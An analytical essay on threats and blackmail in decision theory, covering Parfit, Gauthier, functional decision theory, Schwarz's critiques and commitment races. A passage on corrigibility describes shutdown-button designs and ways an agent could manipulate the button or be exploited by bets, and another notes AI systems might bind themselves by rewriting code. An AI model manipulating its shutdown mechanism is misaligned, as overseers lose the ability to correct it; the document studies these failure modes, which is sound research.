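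The drug breaks the connection between what the man suffers and what he does. It doesn't block communication, since he still hears the threat and feels the pain. The robber can see the drug's effect for himself, which makes it more convincing than a claim to be stubborn. The drug also makes the robber less likely to kill the family to silence them, because a man in that state seems unlikely to write down a number plate. It therefore reduces the risk of harm whether the man gives in or refuses.

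Parfit acknowledges that the drugged man may hurt himself or his children, but he thinks this risk is small because the man has no gun. The side effects end when the drug wears off, whereas an agent permanently in this condition would be safe from robbers but unable to look after a family. Parfit uses the story to argue that it can be rational to make oneself irrational, though he still considers the man's actions under the drug irrational.

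A secret ballot blocks information from the voter to the person threatening her. She can hear and understand the threat, but she can't prove how she voted, so the threatener can't make the punishment depend on her vote. Schelling stresses that secrecy must be compulsory, because someone could order a voter to give it up if it were optional. Voters lose very little under this design, since they can still vote as they like. It works less well against a threatener who can punish a whole village, because the village's vote totals may be public.

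### Acting as if the threatener could not see

The secret ballot prevents a threatener from learning how someone voted. By contrast, one participant in an online discussion of corrigibility (a system's tendency to cooperate when its makers try to correct it or switch it off) considered making an agent act as if a blackmailer did not know something that the blackmailer could actually observe.

The participants were discussing an agent that pursues an ordinary goal unless someone presses a button, which switches its goal to shutting down. To stop the agent from caring whether anyone presses the button, the design adds a correction to its score. If someone presses the button, the agent also gets credit for what it would have expected to achieve under its ordinary goal if no one had.

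Another participant found a way to exploit this correction. Suppose someone is certain to press the button. An outsider asks the agent for 1 unit now and promises 2 units if nobody presses it. The agent will never receive the 2 units, so it should refuse. But its score includes credit for the imaginary case in which nobody presses the button, where paying 1 and receiving 2 is a gain of 1, so it accepts. The participants called this blackmail, though the outsider threatens no harm and is only offering a bad bet.

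A reply proposed repairing the design by separating the physical press from an internal variable that records it, so that the correction would change only the variable. If the outsider's promise depends on whether people physically press the button, the agent now refuses, because even when it imagines the variable reading "not pressed", it expects people to press the button and the outsider to keep the money. But if the promise depends on the variable, the agent still accepts.

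One participant suggested making the agent act as if the variable had no effect on anything else, including what the outsider observes. The agent would then expect to lose 1 and would refuse. The participant added that this sounded very difficult to set up and was an ugly fix. The other participant noted that the outsider offers the deal only because of how the agent's algorithm works, which makes the deal suspicious. But he thought a rule against all such deals would be too rigid, and wondered about a probabilistic version. Many honest deals have the same feature. For example, a lender may offer a system good terms because its algorithm always repays.

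Acting on a false assumption can also cause trouble when there is no blackmailer. If a technician reads the variable to decide when to start a replacement system, an agent that acts as if nobody can read it will not prepare for the replacement. Another proposed design makes the agent choose as though nobody will press the button. Such an agent could arrange to notify its user of every setback so that the user presses the button each time. Since it treats button presses as impossible, it would then treat setbacks as impossible too.

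The later *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* reverses the earlier remedy's assumption. Its agent consists of subagents that act as though nothing else affects the button, whereas the earlier agent acted as though the button affected nothing else. The proposal claims that the agent will therefore not try to manipulate the button. This is its most tentative claim, because bets with outsiders who don't share the assumption might give the agent a reason to manipulate it.

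Such bets could also lose the agent money. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that someone will press the button, and an outsider plans to press it. The outsider offers to pay the agent 1 if nobody presses it, in return for 5 if somebody does. The agent takes the bet because it expects to gain 0.4 on average, then loses 5 when the outsider presses the button.

### Improbable but enormous stakes

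The threats considered so far work because the target thinks the threatener may well follow through. An agent that maximises expected utility can also give in to a threat it thinks is almost certainly empty, if the threatened loss is large enough. Suppose a stranger demands 30 from the clinic's system and threatens a loss of a trillion, and the system thinks there is a one in a billion chance that he can and will carry out the threat. The expected loss is 1,000, far more than the 30 demanded, so a yielding system pays.

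Razdan's preprint about AI agents, *Bounding the Long Tail*, analyses the same weakness using promises instead of threats. Suppose an action would leave the agent worse off by 30, and a stranger promises a reward worth R for doing it. If the agent thinks the stranger will deliver with probability p, the action has an expected value of p × R − 30. As long as p is above zero and doesn't fall as R rises, the stranger can make this positive by naming a large enough R. If p is one in a billion, any reward above 30 billion is enough. The stranger never has to deliver, so he loses nothing by promising, and he can use further promises to make the agent prefer almost anything to anything else.

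The designs for resisting threats don't solve this problem. Pride worth 80 makes little difference when the expected harm is 1,000. A rule of refusing threats could stop the stranger's threat but would not apply to his promise. If the agent is indifferent to one kind of loss, the stranger can name something else it cares about.

One defence is to limit how much any outcome can count. If the clinic's system never counts a loss as more than 1,000, nobody can extract 30 from it unless the chance that they will follow through is above 3%. Razdan thinks such limits are useful but objects to requiring them of every rational agent. An agent may have a goal with no natural limit, and a promised reward such as a longer life might raise the limit itself. A limit also affects decisions that involve no stranger. The system would treat a loss of a million as no worse than a loss of 1,000, and would spend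 too little on preventing the larger loss.

Another defence is to ignore outcomes whose probability is below some cutoff. If the cutoff is fixed, a lottery with enough tickets makes every result less probable than the cutoff, and the agent would have to ignore all of them. Razdan traces this objection to the economist Kenneth Arrow, and adopts a version by Smith in which the cutoff can vary between decisions but can never exceed the probability of the most likely outcome.

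To avoid choosing the cutoff arbitrarily, Razdan would set it no lower than the probability that the agent's own reasoning or perception has failed badly. If a hypothesis is less probable than such a failure, he argues, a failure will be the better explanation of any evidence for it. This doesn't follow. Someone who checks a lottery result may be more likely to misread it than any given ticket is to win, yet she can reasonably believe the number she sees. She could have misread it as any of millions of numbers, so a mistake was unlikely to produce that one.

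The cutoff may also be too low to exclude the stranger's promise. Razdan suggests that a well-designed system might put the probability of such a failure at one in ten billion or less. A promise with one chance in a billion of being true would be above that cutoff, so the system would still act on it. Raising the cutoff would exclude the promise, but it would also make the system ignore real dangers of the same probability. In reply to a similar worry, Razdan says that most catastrophic risks are far more probable than his cutoff, but that reply depends on keeping the cutoff very low.

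## Whether refusing is rational once the threat has been made

An agent that refuses threats as a rule will sometimes refuse when doing so only causes harm. Suppose a threatener is certain to follow through, nobody else will hear about the threat, and the target will never receive another. In the running example, the target loses 100 by refusing and 30 by conceding, and refusing can no longer prevent anything. The target may have had good reason to become an agent that refuses threats, but philosophers disagree about whether that gives it good reason to refuse now.

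### A bomb and a coconut

Gauthier argued for many years that a rational act can leave the agent worse off than another act would have. On his early view, a disposition is rational if having it is likely to be best for the agent, and an act is rational if it results from such a disposition. He wanted to show that it is rational to keep promises even when breaking them would be better for the agent. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit tests this view on threats.

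In Parfit's case Your Fatal Threat, two people live on a desert island, and each can see what the other is disposed to do. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and regularly threatens to explode a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave. The other manages to become a threat-ignorer, which is the only way he can stay free. Then, in a momentary lapse, the threat-fulfiller demands a coconut and threatens to blow them both up if he doesn't get it.

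Parfit considers three principles that Gauthier held or could adopt. Each gives a different condition under which it is rational to act on a disposition:

- **(A)** The agent acquired the disposition because he reasonably believed that it would make his life go better.
- **(B)** He has reason to believe that acquiring it did make his life go better.
- **(C)** He has reason to believe that having it is making his life go better now.

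Gauthier first accepted (A), the view that it is rational to act on a disposition if it was rational to acquire it. On this view, it is rational for the ignorer, who is disposed to ignore threats, to keep the coconut and die. Gauthier later thought that nobody need stick to a disposition that has plainly failed, so he moved to (B), the view that it is rational to act on a disposition as long as we have reason to think that acquiring it improved our lives. Once the ignorer faces the bomb, he no longer has reason to think this, so (B) doesn't support refusing.

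Parfit then supposes that the ignorer would have died some time ago if he had not become an ignorer, perhaps by obeying a fatal order. The disposition has then done him more good than harm, even if it kills him today, so (B) implies that it is rational for him to refuse. Parfit asks why anyone should die for a disposition merely because it once saved his life.

The table assumes that dying is worse for the ignorer than giving in. If giving in meant slavery, death might hardly be a loss, so Parfit adds a rescue party that has just landed on the beach. If the ignorer hands over the coconut, he will soon be free.

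| Principle | Original case | The disposition saved his life earlier | It saved his life, and rescuers have landed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) | Rational to refuse | Rational to refuse | Rational to refuse |
| (B) | No support for refusing | Rational to refuse | Rational to refuse |
| (C) | No support for refusing | No support for refusing | No support for refusing |

Parfit argues that when rescuers are on the beach, even Gauthier must agree that the ignorer should get rid of his disposition if he can. It would then be strange to say that acting on that disposition, and dying as a result, is rational. If the ignorer tries to hand over the coconut but can't bring himself to, that explains his refusal but doesn't make it rational.

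Only (C) avoids these results, but it undermines Gauthier's defence of promises. Someone who could break a promise quickly and secretly would do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break it, and (C) implies that breaking it would be rational.

One compromise is to ignore threats except when ignoring them would be disastrous. Gauthier replied that any such exception might make the disposition less valuable to have before a threat is made. A threat-fulfiller who knew about the exception would have reason to make only threats that would be disastrous to ignore.

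Parfit concludes that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it, which was also his view of the man who drugged himself to resist a robber. The philosopher David Lewis had drawn a similar distinction about nuclear deterrence, arguing that it could be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to actually retaliate. Gauthier answered that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. Parfit replies that the policy requires only the intention or disposition. In the running example, a threatener stays away because it expects a refusal. If it makes the threat anyway, the refusal is an unwelcome side effect of the policy.

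### Comparing a commitment with never having made it

Gauthier gave a more careful account in *Assure and Threaten*, starting with promises. A farmer needs his neighbour's help with the harvest next week, and the neighbour will need his help a week later. The farmer is about to retire to Florida, so he would lose nothing by failing to return the help. If he always does what is best for him at the time, he won't return it. The neighbour will foresee this, and both will harvest alone. To get help, the farmer must sincerely assure the neighbour that he will return it, which he can't do if he thinks returning it would be irrational.

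Gauthier proposes a test for when to keep a commitment. The agent compares how his life will go if he keeps it with how it would have gone if he had never made a commitment of that kind. If keeping it is at least as good, he should keep it, even if breaking it would be better still. If keeping it is worse, the commitment was foolish, and he should do whatever is best now.

Suppose a buyer offers $100 for an object that is worth that much to him, then finds out that the seller would have taken $50. He should still pay $100, because he is no worse off than if he had made no offer. But someone who promises to attend an unimportant meeting, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for a crucial interview, may stay away.

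Gauthier applies the same reasoning to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A wealthy scholar will pay a woman $1 million if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make her ill for a day, and she keeps the money whether or not she drinks it. Kavka thinks drinking it would be irrational, which makes it hard for a rational person to form the intention. Gauthier thinks she should drink it, because she is better off with a million dollars and a day's illness than if she had never formed the intention.

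By Gauthier's test, carrying out a threat that has failed is irrational. The threatener in the running example loses 10 by following through and would have lost nothing by never making the threat. A rational agent who knows that following through would be irrational can't sincerely make the threat. Gauthier admits that this result undermines his own earlier defence of nuclear deterrence.

The test can also rule out useful promises. Suppose exchanging help has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to the farmer and a 20% chance of being worth nothing, while harvesting alone is worth 5. The exchange is worth 6.4 on average, so it makes sense for him to promise to return the help. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise leaves him worse off than harvesting alone, so under the test he doesn't have to keep it. In Gauthier's example, the neighbour would do better to harvest alone than to rely on a promise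 with this exception.

Gauthier previously held that an agent should keep any commitment that was a good bet when he made it. He gave up this view because an agent whose threat has failed has learned that making it did not serve his aims, and carrying it out anyway would disregard that knowledge.

Gauthier allows an agent to judge a whole policy instead of a single threat. Suppose a threatener's policy is to threaten people and punish those who refuse. Four targets pay 30 each, and a fifth refuses. Punishing the fifth costs 10, but the threatener is still 110 better off than if it had never adopted the policy, so following through passes the test. If the punishment cost 200, following through would fail the test. Gauthier calls a threat "apocalyptic" if carrying it out would bring disaster on the threatener, and argues that no rational policy can include one.

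He says little about targets, except that the rational response to a threatener may be a "policy of threat resistance". But the same test can be applied to them. Suppose a yielding agent would have received ten threats and paid 30 each time, losing 300 in total. A refusing agent receives only one threat, which is certain to be carried out, and loses 100. By this test it should refuse, because 100 is less than 300, even though it could escape the threat by paying 30.

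If the one remaining threat were to inflict a loss of 400, the agent would be worse off than if it had never adopted the policy, so it should concede. A threatener who knows this can defeat the policy by threatening a large enough loss. The agent must also estimate how many threats its policy has prevented, which it can't observe directly.

This test gives the same answer as (B) when the ignorer's disposition has already saved his life. Without that disposition he would be dead, so by this test he should keep the coconut and be blown up. Parfit's objection to (B) therefore applies to the test too. Gauthier concedes that no account of rational choice can guarantee that an agent's acts will look best from every point in time.

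Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, traces an earlier version of this dispute, between Parfit and Gauthier, to their different starting points. Parfit starts with an aim, such as making one's life go well, and uses it to judge dispositions and acts separately. Gauthier starts with how a fully rational person would be disposed to choose, and holds that the resulting acts are rational because the disposition is. But Gauthier judges dispositions by how well they serve a person's aims, and Darwall finds it hard to see why acts shouldn't be judged the same way.

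### Why an FDT agent refuses

Functional decision theory (FDT) offers another defence of refusing. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) names Gauthier's essay among earlier proposals of related ideas. But an FDT agent refuses because of how it works out the consequences of refusing, so it doesn't need to have made a commitment.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, illustrate this question with a problem called Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the target. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1 million, unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it herself. She predicts the target's behaviour perfectly, and she runs the program only if she predicts that the target will pay.

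An agent that follows causal decision theory and receives the blackmailer's letter can only choose between losing $1,000 and losing $1 million, because the program is already running. It therefore pays the $1,000. The blackmailer runs the program because she foresees this.

An FDT agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure answered "pay" or "refuse" on receiving such a letter. The blackmailer predicted that answer before running the program, so both her prediction and the agent's act depend on it. If the answer is "pay", she runs the program and the agent loses $1,000. If it is "refuse", she doesn't run it and the agent loses nothing, so the agent refuses.

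An agent's choice can match an earlier prediction without affecting the past, just as two calculators that add the same numbers show the same total without affecting each other. Yudkowsky and Soares think a CDT agent makes a mistake when it imagines acting differently while the prediction stays the same. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator gives a different total for 6,288 + 1,048 while the true sum stays the same.

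If the blackmailer never makes mistakes, an FDT agent never receives a letter. Suppose she always threatens agents that would pay, and mistakenly threatens a small share of those that would refuse. A policy of paying loses $1,000 every time, while a policy of refusing loses an average of $1 million multiplied by her error rate, so the two are equal at an error rate of 0.1%. At 0.09%, the policy of refusing loses $900 on average, so an FDT agent refuses even when it is holding the letter and knows that she predicted wrongly.

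At an error rate above 0.1%, the FDT agent pays. The paper gives 0.011% as an example, but this is probably a mistake for 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusing would lose only $110 on average.

This is the break-even rule for choosing a policy, with q = 1 and the error rate in place of R/T. An FDT agent still uses this rule after receiving the threat.

In Your Fatal Threat, whether an FDT agent yields depends on why the threat-fulfiller lapsed. If he would have made the threat whatever the ignorer was disposed to do, refusing does nothing to prevent it, so an FDT agent hands over the coconut. If he usually threatens only people who yield, the agent must compare a small chance of being blown up with the slavery that yielding would bring, and it may refuse and die as a result.

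Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a case in which CDT and FDT agents both refuse. A homeowner hears a rumour that termites will cost her $1 million. An honest predictor knows whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay. Paying would be evidence that she has no termites, but it can't remove any. An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) pays, because EDT recommends the act that would be the best news. The paper calls this XOR Blackmail, though the predictor doesn't threaten to cause the damage.

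### What is still open to the target

Schwarz, who reviewed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, thinks its advice about blackmail is "insane". He imagines someone who can pay a blackmailer $1, once, to keep a ruinous indiscretion secret. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting her victims' responses, though not infallible. The victim is certain he will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't discourage anyone else. Schwarz says the victim should obviously pay, because he is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be.

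*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* makes the related objection that FDT sometimes recommends an option certain to be worse than another. The recipient of the letter in Mechanical Blackmail faces such a choice, because he knows he will lose $1 million if he refuses and $1,000 if he pays.

In 2022, a commenter on Schwarz's post replied that an FDT agent would pay a small enough demand if the blackmailer were fallible. If exposure would cost the victim $100,000, an FDT agent refuses to pay $1 only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than one in 100,000 of the people who would refuse. If she demands $99,000, the agent refuses as long as she threatens fewer than 99% of them.

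Schwarz accepted the point about fallible blackmailers but observed that a blackmailer could still be reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing to pay $1. His example is then extreme in another way, because for each victim ruined by refusing, about 100,000 others avoid a demand for $1. The others may save slightly more in total than the victim loses, but that is little comfort to someone who knows he is the one being ruined.

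Another reply is that the target can't assume he is real. A LessWrong contributor, quoted by one of Schwarz's readers in 2020, argued that someone who receives the threat might be a hypothetical version of himself that the blackmailer is considering while she decides what to do. If the hypothetical version refuses, the real person probably never receives a threat. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

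The LessWrong post *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* discusses a more concrete version of this reply. If a predictor works by simulating the target, the target may not be able to tell whether he is the simulation. Refusing could then have an ordinary causal effect, because a simulated refusal would lead the blackmailer to leave the real target alone.

But the possibility of being the simulation may not be enough to make a CDT agent refuse. Suppose the agent thinks there is an even chance that it is the simulation, cares only about the real agent's losses, and expects its counterpart to pay. If it pays, the real agent loses $1,000 either way. If it refuses, the real agent loses nothing if the refusal was simulated and $1 million if it was real, an average of $500,000, so the CDT agent still pays. Refusing would be slightly better only if it expected its counterpart to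 refuse too. The argument also doesn't apply to a blackmailer who judges people by their reputation, because then there is no simulation the agent could be.

Schwarz also objects that FDT is incomplete. An FDT agent has to imagine that a procedure gives an answer other than its actual one, which is like imagining that a sum has a different total. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from such a false statement, so the agent needs some other way to work out what would be different. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that finding one is an open problem.

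The gap matters for blackmail because it leaves open whether an agent that imagines its procedure paying a demand for $1 should also imagine it paying demands for $1,000. If it should, imagining one small concession means also imagining many threats; otherwise, it may mean imagining very few. Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that pays, which is at least possible. But that wouldn't settle which other demands such an agent would pay.

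### Which agents do better

Much of Yudkowsky and Soares's case for FDT is that FDT agents avoid blackmail and so keep more of their money. Schwarz replies that whether they keep more depends on which agents we compare. The table shows what would happen to 10,000 agents of each kind in Mechanical Blackmail if the blackmailer's error rate were 0.09%.

| | CDT agents | FDT agents |
|---|---|---|
| Number that receive a letter | 10,000 | 9 |
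| Loss to each agent that receives one | $1,000 | $1 million |
| Total loss | $10 million | $9 million |

FDT agents do better as a group, but those that receive a letter do a thousand times worse than CDT agents. Schwarz agrees that purely selfish FDT agents often have better average results. He prefers to compare the theories across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how those problems arose. That test ignores how often each kind of agent faces each problem, and FDT agents benefit from refusing because it means they are threatened less often.

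Some environments also punish FDT agents. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no decision theory does best everywhere, since someone could always reward people for using a different one. They claim only that FDT appears to do best in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on how the agent behaves in the problem and not on which theory it uses. They admit they can't yet define fairness precisely. For example, if someone punishes everyone who acts as a particular FDT agent would, the punishment depends only on what people do, but that agent always loses.

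*Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, by Schwarz, argues that FDT's supporters have no good reason to treat some problems as fair and others as unfair. In Newcomb's Problem, a transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. FDT agents take only the opaque box and usually leave with $1 million, while CDT agents take both and usually leave with $1,000.

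Schwarz then describes Newcomb's Revenge, in which the predictor puts $1 million in the opaque box only if the agent would have taken both boxes in the original problem. Everyone should now take both boxes. If the predictor is right, CDT agents leave with $1,001,000 and FDT agents with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares would call this unfair, because it rewards what an agent would do in a different problem. Schwarz thinks it is no less fair than the original, which also rewards people for having a particular disposition.

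A reader replied in 2023 that the original problem resembles ordinary life much more closely. People constantly decide whether to trust someone by judging how that person would behave, but they rarely punish trustworthiness. Schwarz accepted that such problems might be common if people cared only about simple things such as money. But people also care about integrity, their reputation and what happens to others, so a CDT agent with those concerns may behave well too.

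People sometimes treat an agent badly because it would refuse to give in to threats. For example, a bank that wants to avoid shootings may hire only tellers who would hand over the money to a robber. An agent's designer should weigh how often such opportunities are lost against the threats that refusal prevents.

FDT can also lead an agent to pay when nobody has threatened it. In an example that Schwarz and one of his readers worked out in 2020, Alice gives Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She convinces him that she would have given him only $10 if she had predicted that he would refuse. A CDT agent in Fred's place keeps the $20. An FDT agent returns $9, because ending up with $11 is better than ending up with $10.

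If Alice is telling the truth, people who would return the money do better than those who wouldn't. If she made the story up, an FDT agent loses $9 for nothing. A blackmailer could use a similar lie, convincing an FDT agent that she would have threatened it whatever it was going to do. The agent would then no longer expect refusal to prevent the threat, and it would pay.

### Disposition, act and design

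People disagree partly because they treat three questions as one: which disposition a target should acquire, what it should do once threatened, and which agent a designer should build. The table gives the answer to each for a case where refusing can no longer influence anyone and the threatener is certain to follow through.

| | Disposition to acquire | Act to choose | Agent to build |
|---|---|---|---|
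| Parfit | Refusing, if it is likely to be best for the target | Concede | Not discussed |
| Gauthier | Refusing, if the policy is worth having | Refuse, unless the target would have been better off without the policy | Not discussed |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Refusing, if mistaken threats are rare enough | Refuse under the same condition | An FDT agent |
| Schwarz | Refusing, if the target can bind itself in advance | Concede, unless the target's own values favour refusing | A CDT agent that cares about others |

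Everyone in the table accepts that it can be worth becoming an agent that refuses, but they disagree, mainly about whether the act of refusing is rational. A critic quoted in *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* holds that decision theory covers only which decisions are sensible, not which dispositions are desirable or how to program an AI. The post replies that the critic is trying to win the argument by definition. Parfit's distinction survives that reply, because asking what would make things go best from now on is different from asking what kind of agent does best overall. If the target can no longer influence anyone, the answer to the first question is to concede.

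An agent that accepts this answer needs something to bind it to refusing. Schwarz says that an agent bound in this way doesn't decide anything when the time comes, but blindly carries out its plan. An FDT agent can reach the same refusal by deliberating, without a binding device, though it may refuse when it shouldn't if it underestimates how often threateners make mistakes.

People may find it hard to become disposed to do something they consider irrational. Parfit grants that believing Gauthier's view might then be useful to them, but he denies that this would make the view true. If a demon rewarded people for believing that rational agents must wear pink bow ties, the belief would be useful but still false. A designer can accept this and still build an agent that refuses, since the agent would prevent the same threats whether or not its refusals count as rational.

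## When the threat comes anyway

A policy of refusal prevents a threat only if the threatener learns of the policy before committing to the threat, believes it, and would lose by being refused. If any condition fails, the threat comes anyway and the refusing agent suffers the harm.

### Threateners who misread the target

In the running example, a threatener that is certain to carry out its threat will leave a target alone only if it is at least 75% sure the target would refuse, as the discussion of brinkmanship showed.

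When few targets refuse, a threatener can rarely be confident enough of a refusal to withhold the threat. Suppose 20 out of 100 targets would refuse, and the threatener judges them by reputations that are accurate 90% of the time. It correctly identifies 18 of the refusers but mistakes 8 of the 80 yielding targets for refusers. About 31% of the 26 apparent refusers would therefore yield, so threatening all 26 is still profitable. The 18 real refusers receive threats even though their reputations are correct.

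If 50 of the 100 would refuse, equally accurate reputations would protect them. Of the 50 targets that looked like refusers, 45 would refuse and only 5 would pay. Reputations that are accurate 95% of the time would also help, because only 4 of 23 apparent refusers would pay, even if refusers are as rare as in the first case. But yielding targets have good reason to imitate whatever signs of refusal the threatener relies on, which makes those signs less accurate.

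An agent can also accidentally damage its reputation for refusing threats. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Blackmail, continued*, a doctor working in Finland describes relatives who threaten complaints and bad press unless a fairly healthy elderly patient goes straight to a nursing home. The doctor had not given in and had suffered little except some badmouthing. But in a couple of cases the relatives demanded what the doctor already thought was medically right, so doing it could look like giving in.

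### Refusers punished as an example

A threatener may threaten a target it knows will refuse, in order to frighten others. *Blackmail, continued* calls this communal blackmail. Its example is plea bargaining in the United States, where, on a common view, prosecutors pile up charges and then offer a lighter sentence to a defendant who pleads guilty. To keep other defendants afraid, they must sometimes try someone who rejects the offer and seek a very harsh sentence. A defendant who announces that he will never accept such an offer makes himself a candidate for this treatment.

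One commenter doubted that this was blackmail, since the prosecutors are using valid laws. As Zimmerman's two prosecutors showed, whether it is blackmail may depend on a prosecutor's reasons for bringing the charges. Whoever refuses faces the same problem whether or not it counts as blackmail.

The post discusses agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT), a forerunner of FDT. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned the facts of its own situation. If every defendant were such an agent, all would refuse and prosecutors would gain nothing by threatening them. If only a few are, prosecutors will still make threats, and those few will receive the harshest sentences. The post concludes that even a perfect UDT agent must sometimes give in.

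Commenters suggested that refusers would be safe if they could prove they were different from other defendants. One of them replied that this isn't enough, because the other defendants must also know that the prosecutor can tell the difference. Otherwise, when they see him let a refuser off, they will conclude that refusing works for anyone.

The prosecutor may not be looking for such differences. Another commenter compared him to a short computer script that threatens everyone with many charges, then convicts those who plead guilty on reasonable terms and punishes the rest severely. The script ignores anything a defendant announces. Prosecutors have little reason to change it while most defendants accept the offer. In the running example, a threatener that faces 1,000 targets who yield and 10 who refuse gains 30,000 from those who yield and loses 100 by punishing those who refuse. Threatening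 everyone stops being profitable only when three-quarters of the targets refuse.

Fewer refusers may be enough if the threatener can punish only some of them. A commenter cited estimates that 90% or more of American criminal cases end in plea bargains, which suggests that the courts could not cope if most defendants insisted on a trial. Suppose a prosecutor can try only 10 of 100 defendants, and each defendant loses 30 by pleading guilty or 100 by going to trial. If 10 refuse to plead guilty, all of them go to trial and lose 100. If 34 refuse, each has about a 29% chance of a trial and so loses about 29 on average, slightly less than by pleading guilty. With 34 or more refusing, none of them would do better on average by pleading guilty instead.

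Getting 34 defendants to refuse is difficult, because anyone who refuses when fewer do would be better off pleading guilty. The prosecutor can also raise the number needed by improving his offer. If the penalty for pleading guilty is only 20, more than 50 defendants have to refuse. The commenter recalled an attempt to organise defendants in one district, but didn't remember the outcome and guessed that it had failed. Someone else proposed that the group compensate the members who would lose the least by refusing.

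A threatener who makes an example of someone bears the burden of carrying out the punishment and may also gain a reputation for ruthlessness. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, such a reputation may earn respect in the mafia but probably hurts threateners more often than it helps them, though this is far from clear.

### Commitment races

A threatener can also avoid being deterred if it commits itself to a threat before it learns the target's policy. A flexible target refuses a threatener that is still deciding whether to make a threat but concedes to one that has already bound itself to follow through, while a firm target refuses both.

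| | Threatener checks the policy first | Threatener commits without checking |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible target | Target 0, threatener 0 | Target −30, threatener +30 |
| Firm target | Target 0, threatener 0 | Target −100, threatener −10 |

A threatener that checks first leaves both targets alone. One that commits without checking gains overall if more than a quarter of targets are flexible.

Once the threatener has committed itself, a firm target loses 70 more than it would by yielding. Firmness can help only by discouraging threateners from committing blindly, and it can do that only if they learn how common firm targets are before they commit.

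Each side therefore gains by being the one that doesn't adapt to the other. This is a problem for the usual argument for refusal, which is that threateners have a reason to stay away from a target that will never concede. By the same reasoning, targets have a reason to concede to a threatener that will always follow through, so the argument doesn't show which side should adapt.

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) uses "consequentialist" narrowly, for an agent that chooses entirely by expected consequences and doesn't care whether its present options result from someone's earlier malice. He calls such agents "bullies" because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and "cowards" because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. Whichever agent commits first can largely control the others, so each wants to commit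 as early as possible.

Which agent moves first depends on what each has learned about the other when it makes its choice. An agent that works out its rival's commitment before making its own is effectively the second mover, even if the rival acts years later. Learning about a rival can therefore weaken an agent's bargaining position, which gives the agent a reason to commit while it still knows very little.

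If each side commits without knowing what the other has committed to, they may be unable to avoid a disaster, even if both only want to resist bullying. Kokotajlo imagines two agents that each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but define fairness differently. One accepts the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other accepts the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

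Suppose two farmers share a spring that yields 100 units of water a day. The first can use at most 50 units and the second can use all 100. Each unit is worth the same to both, and neither gets any water unless they agree. The Nash solution gives each farmer 50 units. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of the most they can use, which is about 33 units for the first and 67 for the second. If the first insists on the Nash share and the second on the Kalai–Smorodinsky share, together they demand about 117 units. Each thinks the other is demanding too much, and each has promised to punish excessive demands.

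Kokotajlo argues that even sensible agents may commit too early to foresee this danger and choose better commitments. They would benefit collectively from thinking longer, but each gains individually by committing sooner. As a toddler, a friend of his threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets. He asks the reader to imagine how badly this would have gone if she had been able to bind herself to that threat.

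People rarely fight to the death over such things, partly because they find it hard to commit themselves and have reputations to protect. Kokotajlo is concerned about future AI systems, which might be able to commit themselves by changing their own code and might be harder to retaliate against. He describes his claims as "weakly held" and is not certain that the problem is big.

### Whether updateless agents escape the race

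An FDT agent looks like the flexible target in the table, since it pays if the threat would have come however it was going to respond. Threateners would then have reason to become agents that make threats regardless of how the target will respond.

An FDT agent could respond by asking why a threatener commits without checking. A driver should swerve to avoid a falling rock, because rocks don't fall in order to make drivers swerve. But if a threatener made itself as unresponsive as a rock because it expected targets to yield, refusing removes its reason for doing so, so the agent should refuse this threatener too.

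That reply has two weaknesses. First, the agent may be unable to tell a threatener that made itself unresponsive from one that always was. Second, refusal deters only threateners that anticipate it. If a threatener wrongly expected the agent to concede, it has already committed itself, and the agent loses 100 by refusing.

Updatelessness faces the same difficulty. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Martín Soto argues that an agent has to decide how much its later choices should depend on what it learns. If they depend on what its rival does, the agent can avoid a collision, but the rival can exploit it. Ignoring the rival's actions prevents this exploitation but risks a collision.

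Yudkowsky objected in a comment that an updateless agent should never need to stay ignorant, because it can learn anything and still respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said this doesn't solve the hard problem of deciding which information should change the agent's behaviour. The earlier self must make that decision using only its initial beliefs, so two updateless agents with different initial beliefs may adopt policies that clash.

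DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, illustrates this with the game of Chicken. If both drivers refuse to let their choice depend on what the other has chosen, they are back to choosing simultaneously. Suppose both get 0 if they both swerve and −100 if they both go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. Going straight is better for a driver who is more than about 95% sure that the other will swerve. If both start out 96% sure, both go straight and crash.

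DiGiovanni accepts that an updateless agent can avoid some bad commitments. If it bound itself to one idea of fairness only because it had not thought of another, it can do what a wiser version of its earlier self would have chosen. But it may have kept its demand independent of its rival's on purpose, to bargain harder, and more thought doesn't remove that motive.

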